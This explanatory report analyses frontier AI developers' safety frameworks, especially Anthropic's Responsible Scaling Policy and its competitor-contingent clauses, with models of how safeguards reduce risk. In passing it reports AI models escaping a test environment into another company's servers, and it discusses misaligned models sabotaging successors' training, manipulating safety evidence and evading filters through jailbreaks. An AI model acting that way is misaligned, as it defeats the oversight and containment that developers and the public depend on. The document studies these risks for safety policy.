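# Unilateral and industry-wide safety commitments by AI developers

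## Safety frameworks at frontier AI developers

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish safety commitments. A company might promise to test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to hold a model back until certain protections are ready. Unilateral, or unconditional, commitments hold whatever competitors do. Others bind the company only if its competitors take the same precautions. A company may also recommend a precaution to the whole industry without promising to take it alone. The distinction matters because a handful of companies compete closely and much of the harm that people fear from AI would be the same whichever company's model caused it. For example, if one developer's model refuses to help build a biological weapon, that does not prevent the weapon from being built with help from another developer's model.

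### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest existing level of capability. At the end of 2026, three companies clearly fit the description: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. A cutting-edge model costs billions of dollars, and only five companies had been able to spend that much by May 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI were among the five but had achieved little with the money.

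The three leading developers are very close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 169, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a three-point gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress. Even that gap may not be meaningful, since the margin of error on some earlier scores spans about five points. A few weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

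GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and as of July 2026 no later model had held it for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

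The next group of developers is months behind. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI also found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that stopped for a year would therefore fall behind its nearest rivals and probably lose its lead over most of the field.

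In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly backed the call. But launches continued in October, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

### Model weights and mitigations

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they encode everything the model can do. A large model's weights fill terabytes of storage. The research organization RAND (2024) identified weights as most worth protecting because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model, and the developer can no longer monitor or block what the thief does with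 it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who steals a model can train it to stop refusing. Anthropic (2023) judged that this would almost certainly take less than one percent of the original training cost.

A mitigation, or safeguard, is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. Five kinds appear repeatedly below.

- **Misuse filters** stop users from getting dangerous help. The plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, dating from October 2024, has four layers. Access controls fit the safeguards to the customer. Small AI models called classifiers scan requests and answers as they appear. Slower and more thorough checks follow afterwards, and a response team patches any new "jailbreak", a trick for getting past the filters.
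- **Weight security** keeps the weights from being copied. In the same plan, an employee who needs access to the weights gets it temporarily and with a colleague's approval, and fake weights serve as bait for intruders.
- **Alignment work** is training and testing meant to make a model do what its developers intend. Filters guard against a malicious user. Alignment work deals with the possibility that the model itself misbehaves with no malicious user involved.
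- **Monitoring** means recording and reviewing what a model does, inside the company as well as outside. For its more dangerous future models, Anthropic promised in 2023 to keep internal logs for at least 30 days and to check them for unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world.
- **Delay** means postponing further training, or release, until the other safeguards are good enough.

Delay takes time that a developer with a lead of a few months doesn't have, while the other four require money, staff and some inconvenience.

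In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about similar models. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, from the general public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at such attacks, and relied on filters to block dangerous requests from ordinary users. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Anthropic's caution allowed selected partners to use Mythos to find and repair software flaws before its public release, as Epoch AI recounted, but it did not keep models of similar strength from the public for long.

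### Capability thresholds, safety frameworks and levels

Developers usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to require stronger mitigations. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, was the ability to give people with only a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model had reached this threshold, Anthropic compared what such people could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources available in 2023.

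A safety framework is a developer's published policy that lists its thresholds and says what it will do when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts twelve companies that had such a policy by March 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. The frameworks most often cover the dangers of biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A typical framework also has rules for testing models, securing their weights and adding safeguards on release, and it states the conditions under which the company will stop releasing or developing a model.

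The frameworks aim to keep risk "acceptable", but METR pointed out that nobody agrees on what level of risk that is. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that tests can show a model is able to do something dangerous, but that one tester's failure to get a dangerous result does not prove a more skilled tester would fail too.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level sets the safeguards required for models that pose a given degree of danger. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help.

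RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) rank a system by the attackers it can probably keep out. SL1 stops amateurs, SL3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees, SL4 stops most ordinary operations by leading state hackers, and SL5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The upper end of RAND's scale matters most here because nobody can buy that level of security ready-made. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, and that some of the work might take years. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about the top two levels, and a few doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) specifies what a company should build to reach SL5, but building it still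 takes time.

### The if-then policy of September 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy requires work to stop if a model has a given capability and the corresponding safeguards are not in place. "Scaling" in the title means making models more capable, mainly by training them with more computing power.

Conditional commitments are appealing because people who disagree about AI can still accept them. Someone who expects dangerous abilities within a year and someone who expects them never to appear can both agree on what should happen if they do. The sceptic expects such a rule to be little burden. The conditional approach also let Anthropic postpone defining later safety levels. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

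The rule required some safeguards, mostly weight security, to be in place before Anthropic trained a model past the threshold, because someone could steal a dangerous model and do harm with it even if the company never released it. Other safeguards, such as filters and tests in which outside experts tried to extract dangerous help, had to be in place before anyone used the model.

To avoid crossing a threshold unknowingly, Anthropic planned to test models during training after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in method. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If a model narrowly avoided triggering the warning, the next test would come after only a fourfold increase, before the model became dangerous.

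What happened after an alarm depended on what was ready:

1. If the safeguards for the next level already existed, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they did not, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write better tests and update the policy before going on.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
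4. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

In its review a year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. The company thought the resulting risk was minimal because model abilities were improving smoothly at the time.

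Anthropic's 2023 policy hardly took competitors into account. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It measured a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, and explicitly excluded other companies' models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom" in which competitors weaken their safeguards in response to each other. The one exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government that year, Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and would like every frontier developer to adopt one.

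In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that some safeguards make sense only if other companies match them.

### A year's work and a three-month lead

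A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty behind that change. A developer tests its next model and finds that it has crossed a threshold. The safeguard its framework requires, perhaps security strong enough to keep out state hackers, will take a year to build. Two rivals are three months behind, and neither is building such a safeguard.

Suppose the developer pauses as promised. After three months, both rivals have poorly protected models as dangerous as the one it is holding back. After twelve months, the safeguard is finished and the developer can resume, but the rivals are nine months ahead, or about ten points on Epoch's index at the recent rate of progress. During that year, the public faces none of the three dangerous models for the first three months and two of them for the remaining nine.

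If the company continues, it keeps its lead, but the danger arrives three months sooner and comes from a company that had promised to prevent it. If all three companies had stopped for the year, none would have lost its place, and there would have been no unprotected model to steal.

The case is hard because the safeguard takes a long time to build and rivals are doing nothing. The developer would be in a much easier position if it needed only a filter that takes a few weeks to build, or if rivals were already working on the same security measures. It has to write its framework, and decide which promises it can sensibly make alone, before it knows which situation it will face.

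## Five kinds of safety commitment, from unconditional pledge to industry-wide recommendation

Safety commitments depend on competitors in different ways. To compare them, we can write each as a rule that sets a minimum for the developer's own safeguards. Suppose there are only two levels. Basic safeguards, such as misuse filters, are those a company can maintain whatever its rivals do. Strong safeguards, such as security against state hackers, are slow and expensive to build, but risk would stay low if every frontier developer had them.

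| Kind | Rule for the developer's own safeguards | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional commitment | At least a stated level, whatever rivals have | Falling below that level |
| Public goal without a pledge | No minimum. The developer names a target and a date, and reports whether it got there | Hiding a failure |
| Competitor-contingent commitment | At least basic, and strong if all rivals are strong or if the developer is far ahead | Staying at basic when the condition holds |
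| Lowering clause | Strong, but the developer may drop to basic if a rival has only basic safeguards | Dropping to basic when every rival is strong |
| Industry-wide recommendation | No minimum. The author thinks every developer should have strong safeguards | Nothing the author does with its own safeguards |

An unconditional commitment can be demanding. A company could promise strong safeguards whatever happens, as Anthropic's 2023 policy nearly did. A lowering clause is always an exception to some stronger promise. Public goals and industry-wide recommendations often contain a policy's most ambitious language, but a developer can fall short of either without breaking a promise.

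Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy contains every kind except an explicit lowering clause, which earlier versions had.

### The company's plan and its recommendations for the industry

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July 8. Its central table has a row for each of four dangers. Each row gives a capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan, and its recommendation for the whole industry.

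A model meets the threshold in the top row if it can help someone with an undergraduate science degree, for example, make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's best models already meet it. The company says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. For the industry, it recommends that each developer present a strong argument that its model won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it. This is close to Anthropic's own commitment. The company expects to meet the industry standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt and may find a way past its protections.

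Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ much more on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. (In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the concern was damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, comparable damage has been enough.) Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. But it recommends that the industry keep out even well-funded attackers, which would probably require security close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and misaligned models, but it doesn't say this about new kinds of weapons.

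The row on misaligned models covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely. For example, a model working inside an AI company might tamper with its successor's training. Anthropic plans to disclose its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. The industry-wide recommendation is for developers to make a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen, eventually backed by measures such as code review, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive.

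The last row covers automated research and development. A company reaches this threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year's improvements in computing power and methods are together worth a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at double speed is worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

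At this point, Anthropic plans to complete experimental "moonshot" security projects, record and analyze all critical AI development inside the company, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It also plans to publish its findings and have an outside expert review them. Its recommendations for the industry go further. Neither a team backed by a leading state nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, should gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. Developers should also show that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

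According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told US securities regulators on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

### Three scenarios involving competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of its three scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

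In the "Anthropic in the lead" scenario, the company has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the industry. If it can't make that argument, it must delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant". Because the leading developers are so close in capability, the company would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

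"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers the opposite case, in which Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay if it has not yet done so. The obligation does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless or reveals too little for Anthropic to judge.

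The "general upleveling" scenario is the easiest of the three conditions to satisfy and carries the weakest duty. It requires only one competitor and applies at any level of capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt an equivalent at similar or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but it doesn't have to delay anything while doing so.

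The hypothetical developer with a three-month lead and two careless rivals would fall outside both scenarios that can require a delay, because its lead is too short for one and its rivals are too careless for the other. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In version 3.1 of the policy, it also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

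In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the company's recent measures as voluntary, unilateral first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic does so, the delay is an action rather than a commitment, because it sets no rule for later models. Anthropic also made an unconditional commitment, outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, to let in embedded evaluators, who are independent examiners with access similar to an employee's.

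### Public goals and Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which in October 2026 listed five with target dates. For instance, the company aimed to automate investigations of cyberattacks that use its models by January 1, 2027, and to achieve most of a long list of security improvements by July 1. The policy calls such goals "not hard commitments", and the company can change them. It says only that it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't achieve it. The company hopes a public deadline will make different departments cooperate on work that commercial pressure would otherwise push aside.

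Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive includes successes, delays and one retired goal. In February, the company had only moderate confidence that it could build an automated system better at finding jailbreaks than its paid outside testers. It finished the system in October, three months early. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, usually in a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months.

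Anthropic moved the deadline for a study of how it would operate under extreme security from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. It then judged the goal "broadly achieved", although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan. It retired another goal, which was to keep Claude's training consistent with the document that describes how Claude should behave. It had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and it admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended.

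Anthropic reported the changes and gave reasons, which is roughly how a public goal without a pledge should work. But it also decided for itself what "broadly achieved" meant. Williams and Freund similarly object that, in the system as a whole, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

The Risk Reports are a firmer obligation. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. In each report, the company must estimate the risks that remain after safeguards, explain why the benefits justify them, and say whether it has crossed the thresholds in its table and meets its own recommendations for the industry. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misaligned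 models on eight numbered claims, the first being that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also includes Claude's review of that argument.

Extra duties apply when Anthropic decides that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its marginal contribution is small. It must then:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors;
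- explain how the comparison affected its decision;
- set out the benefits of continuing; and
- describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors.

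These duties make it harder to use competitors' behavior as an unspoken excuse. They don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead, and they apply only if the company itself concludes that the industry's risk is high. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The Trust can request a review in other cases.

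### From a high default to a low one

Williams and Freund describe the move to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with a lower level and promises to raise it if competitors have strong safeguards or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic based the change on the disadvantages of pausing unilaterally, and did not weaken the safeguards it already had.

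If a developer has no clear lead and knows exactly what its rivals are doing, the two policies can produce the same result. When all its rivals have strong safeguards, both policies require the developer to have them too. When even one rival has only basic safeguards, both allow the developer to do the same. The policies differ when the developer doesn't know how strong its rivals' safeguards are, because the old policy requires it to keep its own strong and the new one allows basic safeguards.

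To see how large the difference can be, suppose a developer has two rivals and no significant lead. Each rival independently has an 80 percent chance of having strong safeguards, and the developer never does more than its policy requires. If it can observe both rivals perfectly, it will have strong safeguards under either policy when both rivals have them, which happens 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

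Now suppose the developer has only a 50 percent chance of learning what each rival is doing. Under the old policy, it lowers its safeguards if it discovers that a rival's are weak. The chance of discovering this about a particular rival is 10 percent (0.2 × 0.5), so the developer keeps strong safeguards 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Under the new policy, it keeps strong safeguards only if it confirms that both rivals have them. The chance of confirming this is 40 percent for each rival (0.8 × 0.5) and 16 percent for both (0.4 × 0.4). The rivals behave the same way in every case. If the developer could learn nothing about them, it would always keep strong safeguards under the old policy and never under the new one.

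The example covers only what each policy requires, so it probably overstates the difference in practice. The old policy allowed but didn't require Anthropic to lower its safeguards, and Anthropic can do more than the new policy requires. Voluntary caution would narrow the gap, because the new policy leaves the choice to the developer far more often. Still, uncertainty is likely to be common, since Anthropic warns in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

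### Promises that are hard to classify

Anthropic's table uses both "we will" and "we expect to." "We will maintain" the ASL-3 protections would ordinarily be read as a promise, and "we expect" to meet the recommendation for the industry as a forecast, which could prove wrong without breaking a promise. But "we will" is less firm than it looks. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic describes the company plans as ones it *expects* to achieve whatever others do. A footnote adds that the company column only summarizes commitments found elsewhere and creates no separate plans.

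The plan to record and analyze all critical AI development is hard to classify. In the table, Anthropic says it "will" do this at the threshold for automated research. The Roadmap gives the details and lists the plan as a goal with a target date of January 1, 2027. Seven weeks before that date, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold. It broke no promise, because the table gives no deadline and the Roadmap contains no hard commitments. The plan is therefore best classified as a public goal. The firmest unconditional commitments in version 3.4 are procedural, such as publishing Risk Reports and sharing the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees.

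A company can also make a pledge that it is able to revise. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. Such a pledge can still be unconditional, because that means only that it doesn't depend on competitors. Until the board changes the policy, the company has to keep it or be seen to break it. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore goes too far when he concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the result is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

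The reason for a revision helps show what kind of commitment a company had made. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, saying that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the detailed warning tests for ASL-4 that it had originally promised, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. The stated reason did not involve competitors, so this was an unconditional commitment that the company withdrew. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it thought competitors might not do the same. In practice, that promise had a lowering clause that the board could use by rewriting the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy does not limit the board's reasons for weakening a commitment.

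The hardest case is a promise whose condition nobody can observe. Even Anthropic's own progress is difficult to measure. Its August report put the acceleration of AI progress below the factor of two that the threshold requires. According to Zinner, METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

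They were working with one company's confidential data. To apply the scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic would need to confidently judge several other companies, mostly from what they choose to publish. If it can't, the promise to match them has no effect, and its safeguards stay at the level it has promised unconditionally. Anthropic says that commitments like these may help to the extent that other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety. Anthropic would have no duty to match a rival's excellent safeguards if the rival kept them secret.

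## Which safeguards reduce risk when only one developer adopts them

Some safeguards are worth adopting even if a developer doesn't know whether its rivals will adopt them, because each developer that adopts one removes its own share of the risk. Others achieve very little until every careless developer has adopted them too.

Economists draw the same distinction among public goods, which benefit even people who don't pay for them and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the safety and security of frontier models as a global public good. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways in which separate contributions can combine to produce a public good, and Varian illustrates them with a city's defenses in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The strength of a city wall may depend on the builders' total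 effort, or on the wall's height at its lowest point, the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, its safety depends on the best single effort.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts problems between countries in the same way. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, so cutting a ton helps the climate equally wherever it happens. Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, because the effort fails if the disease survives in even one country. Deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort, because one country could build a missile system that protects all the others (Anomaly, 2009, *Book Review*).

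Whether an AI safeguard reduces risk when only one developer adopts it depends on how the harm would happen, especially on whether the person causing it can choose between models.

### Misuse filters

Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and attackers initially divide evenly among them. An attacker succeeds 20 percent of the time with an unfiltered model and 2 percent with a filtered one. These figures are illustrative. The table shows the average success rate for different shares of attackers who switch to an unfiltered model after encountering a filter.

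| Developers with filters | No attackers switch | Half switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Two | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| All three | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If only one of the three developers has a filter and no attackers switch developers, the average success rate is (2 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3, or 14 percent. If half of the attackers who meet the filter switch to a developer without one, that group's success rate rises from 2 to 11 percent, and the overall average rises to 17 percent. If they all switch, the average is 20 percent, the same as with no filter.

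If no blocked attackers switch to another model, the filters' effects add up, and each filter removes six percentage points. If all of them switch, protection depends on the weakest link, so the first two filters remove nothing and the third removes 18 points. If half switch, the first two filters remove three points each and the third removes 12, because it leaves attackers no unfiltered model to switch to. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) calls intermediate cases like this "weaker-link".

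The value of a filter that only one developer uses therefore depends on how readily attackers switch to another developer's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) ask when a developer could weaken its misuse safeguards to a rival's level without adding risk, assuming that the two models are equally capable. Under those conditions, keeping the stronger safeguards would not reduce risk.

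Attackers would have to know about the rival's riskier model. The researchers call this questionable, since information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker may use the best-known model instead. Attackers would also have to be able to switch easily. They probably can in most cases, but moving from a company's hosted service to an open model can be difficult, so the researchers call this condition questionable too. Finally, attackers would have to gain nothing from using both models together, which the researchers consider unlikely because different models have different strengths.

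If the ratings are right, a filter that only one developer adopts nearly always does some good. But the ratings are judgments, not measurements of what attackers do. The average attacker may also be the wrong one to consider, because the people most able to carry out a catastrophic attack are probably also the best informed and the most willing to put up with an awkward open model. Suppose nine in ten attackers never switch to an open model, but the one in ten who do account for half the danger. The filter would then keep 90 percent of its effect on the number of successful attacks but only half of its effect on the harm.

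A filter reduces risk much more when its developer is ahead of its rivals. Until they catch up, attackers can't get the new ability from another developer, so one filter protects as much as three would. This protection lasts a few months if the lead does. Defenders can use that time, as Anthropic's partners did when they repaired software flaws with Mythos.

Filters also place a fairly small burden on the developer. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards unilaterally, with a reasonable burden on its operations.

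### Accidents and loss of control

One developer can reduce accidents among its own users, even though attackers can look for a weaker model elsewhere. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions or gives dangerous medical advice, fixing it is just as useful when a worse chatbot exists. Williams and colleagues expect such harm to grow with the number of people exposed to risky models. If three equally risky models have equal numbers of users, one developer can prevent up to a third of the accidents.

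A safeguard adopted by only one developer will prevent fewer harms if it annoys users so much that they leave for a riskier model. Barrett describes a similar problem with pollution in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When countries cut their emissions, their industries' costs rise and some of the polluting production moves abroad.

A developer can also reduce the total risk by itself when the danger is that its own model will escape its control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, a report by the Slovenian news site 24ur.com. Better containment at OpenAI might have prevented this without any change at Google or Anthropic, whose own containment had no bearing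 on the breakout.

Suppose three developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious loss of control. The chance that at least one of them has one is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0 percent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 0.1 percent, the total falls to 1 − (0.99² × 0.999), or about 2.1 percent. If a second developer does the same, the total falls to about 1.2 percent, and a third brings it to 0.3 percent. Each developer lowers the total by about 0.9 percentage points, whether it acts first or last.

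A careful developer's improvement prevents almost as many accidents when one rival is reckless as when none is. If the reckless rival's risk is 10 percent, the improvement lowers the total risk from 11.8 percent to 11.0 percent, a small proportion of the total.

The arithmetic depends on the accidents being independent, but developers use similar training methods and may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a hidden flaw causes a loss of control at all three companies or at none. The total risk is then 1 percent, and one developer's fix does not reduce it because the other two would still fail. On the other hand, Williams and colleagues point out that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's harmful behavior, which would make each additional escape more dangerous. Shared flaws probably reduce the benefit of acting alone, but they would have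 to be nearly universal to remove it.

Google's treatment of misuse and misalignment fits this reasoning. When Google judges whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough for release, it may consider whether another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected. Its list of factors for misalignment and automated research doesn't include this comparison.

The way developers' risks combine also affects which outside subsidies improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a mathematical study of competing developers, finds that for some ways their risks combine, subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer improves safety more than subsidizing any of its competitors. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

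### Published research and pace

Safety research by one developer can reduce risk across the industry. If one developer discovers a reliable way to detect deception by a model and publishes it, every developer can use it, and a second team that finds a worse method adds little. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, counts sharing information, tools and early warnings as a type of mitigation in its own right.

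A safety method protects people only where developers use it. In Barrett's history of polio, a private American foundation paid for the research behind two vaccines, which doctors then used around the world. One successful effort was enough to produce that knowledge, but eradicating polio requires every country to eliminate it. Similarly, any developer can copy a published filter design, but if all attackers switch to models without the filter whenever they can, the design lowers their success rate from 20 percent to 2 percent only when all three developers install it. Publication helps by making installation cheaper for developers that would otherwise not install it.

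One developer may pay for such research even though its rivals benefit for free, but according to Barrett, only if its own benefit exceeds the full cost. That is plausible when it needs the method for its own models anyway. Otherwise, each developer has a reason to wait for another to do the research. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments confirming the prediction that people leave the work to others most often when only the best effort counts.

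Reducing risk by slowing down is much harder for a developer acting alone, because the fastest developer determines when a dangerous ability first exists. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". A leading developer that stops can delay the ability by at most the length of its lead, and a developer in second place can't delay it at all.

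One developer pausing alone can still reduce the number of dangerous models in existence. In the earlier example of a year's pause with two rivals three months behind, at least one dangerous model exists for nine months instead of twelve, a 25 percent reduction. Counting each model separately, the pause reduces exposure from 30 model-months (12 + 9 + 9) to 18 (9 + 9), a 40 percent reduction. The 40 percent figure is the better guide to the risk of accidents, because each model adds to that risk, while the 25 percent figure is better for attackers who need only one unprotected model. Neither figure includes what happens after the year ends.

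### What the developer gets back

A safeguard can be worth adopting for the developer's own benefit even if it does little for everyone else. In a similar case from public health, all the rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home before the global eradication campaign began, according to Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Eradication required every country to eliminate the disease, but each country could protect its own citizens in the meantime.

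Securing model weights also protects a developer's intellectual property. Williams and colleagues add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, business partners and talented staff, and can limit the damage to a company's name after an incident. A company that adopts safeguards early may also have more influence over later regulation.

Legal liability could make a safeguard worthwhile for a developer even if the safeguard would not have prevented the harm. The same researchers imagine someone who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause it. Precautions at only one mine would not have prevented the cancer, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold each mine liable. The researchers suggest that AI developers might face similar claims when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example by producing fake intimate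 images, although they don't offer a full legal analysis.

A developer probably benefits most from its own safeguards when they prevent ordinary, visible failures. Its benefit from preventing a catastrophe is far smaller than the public's, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

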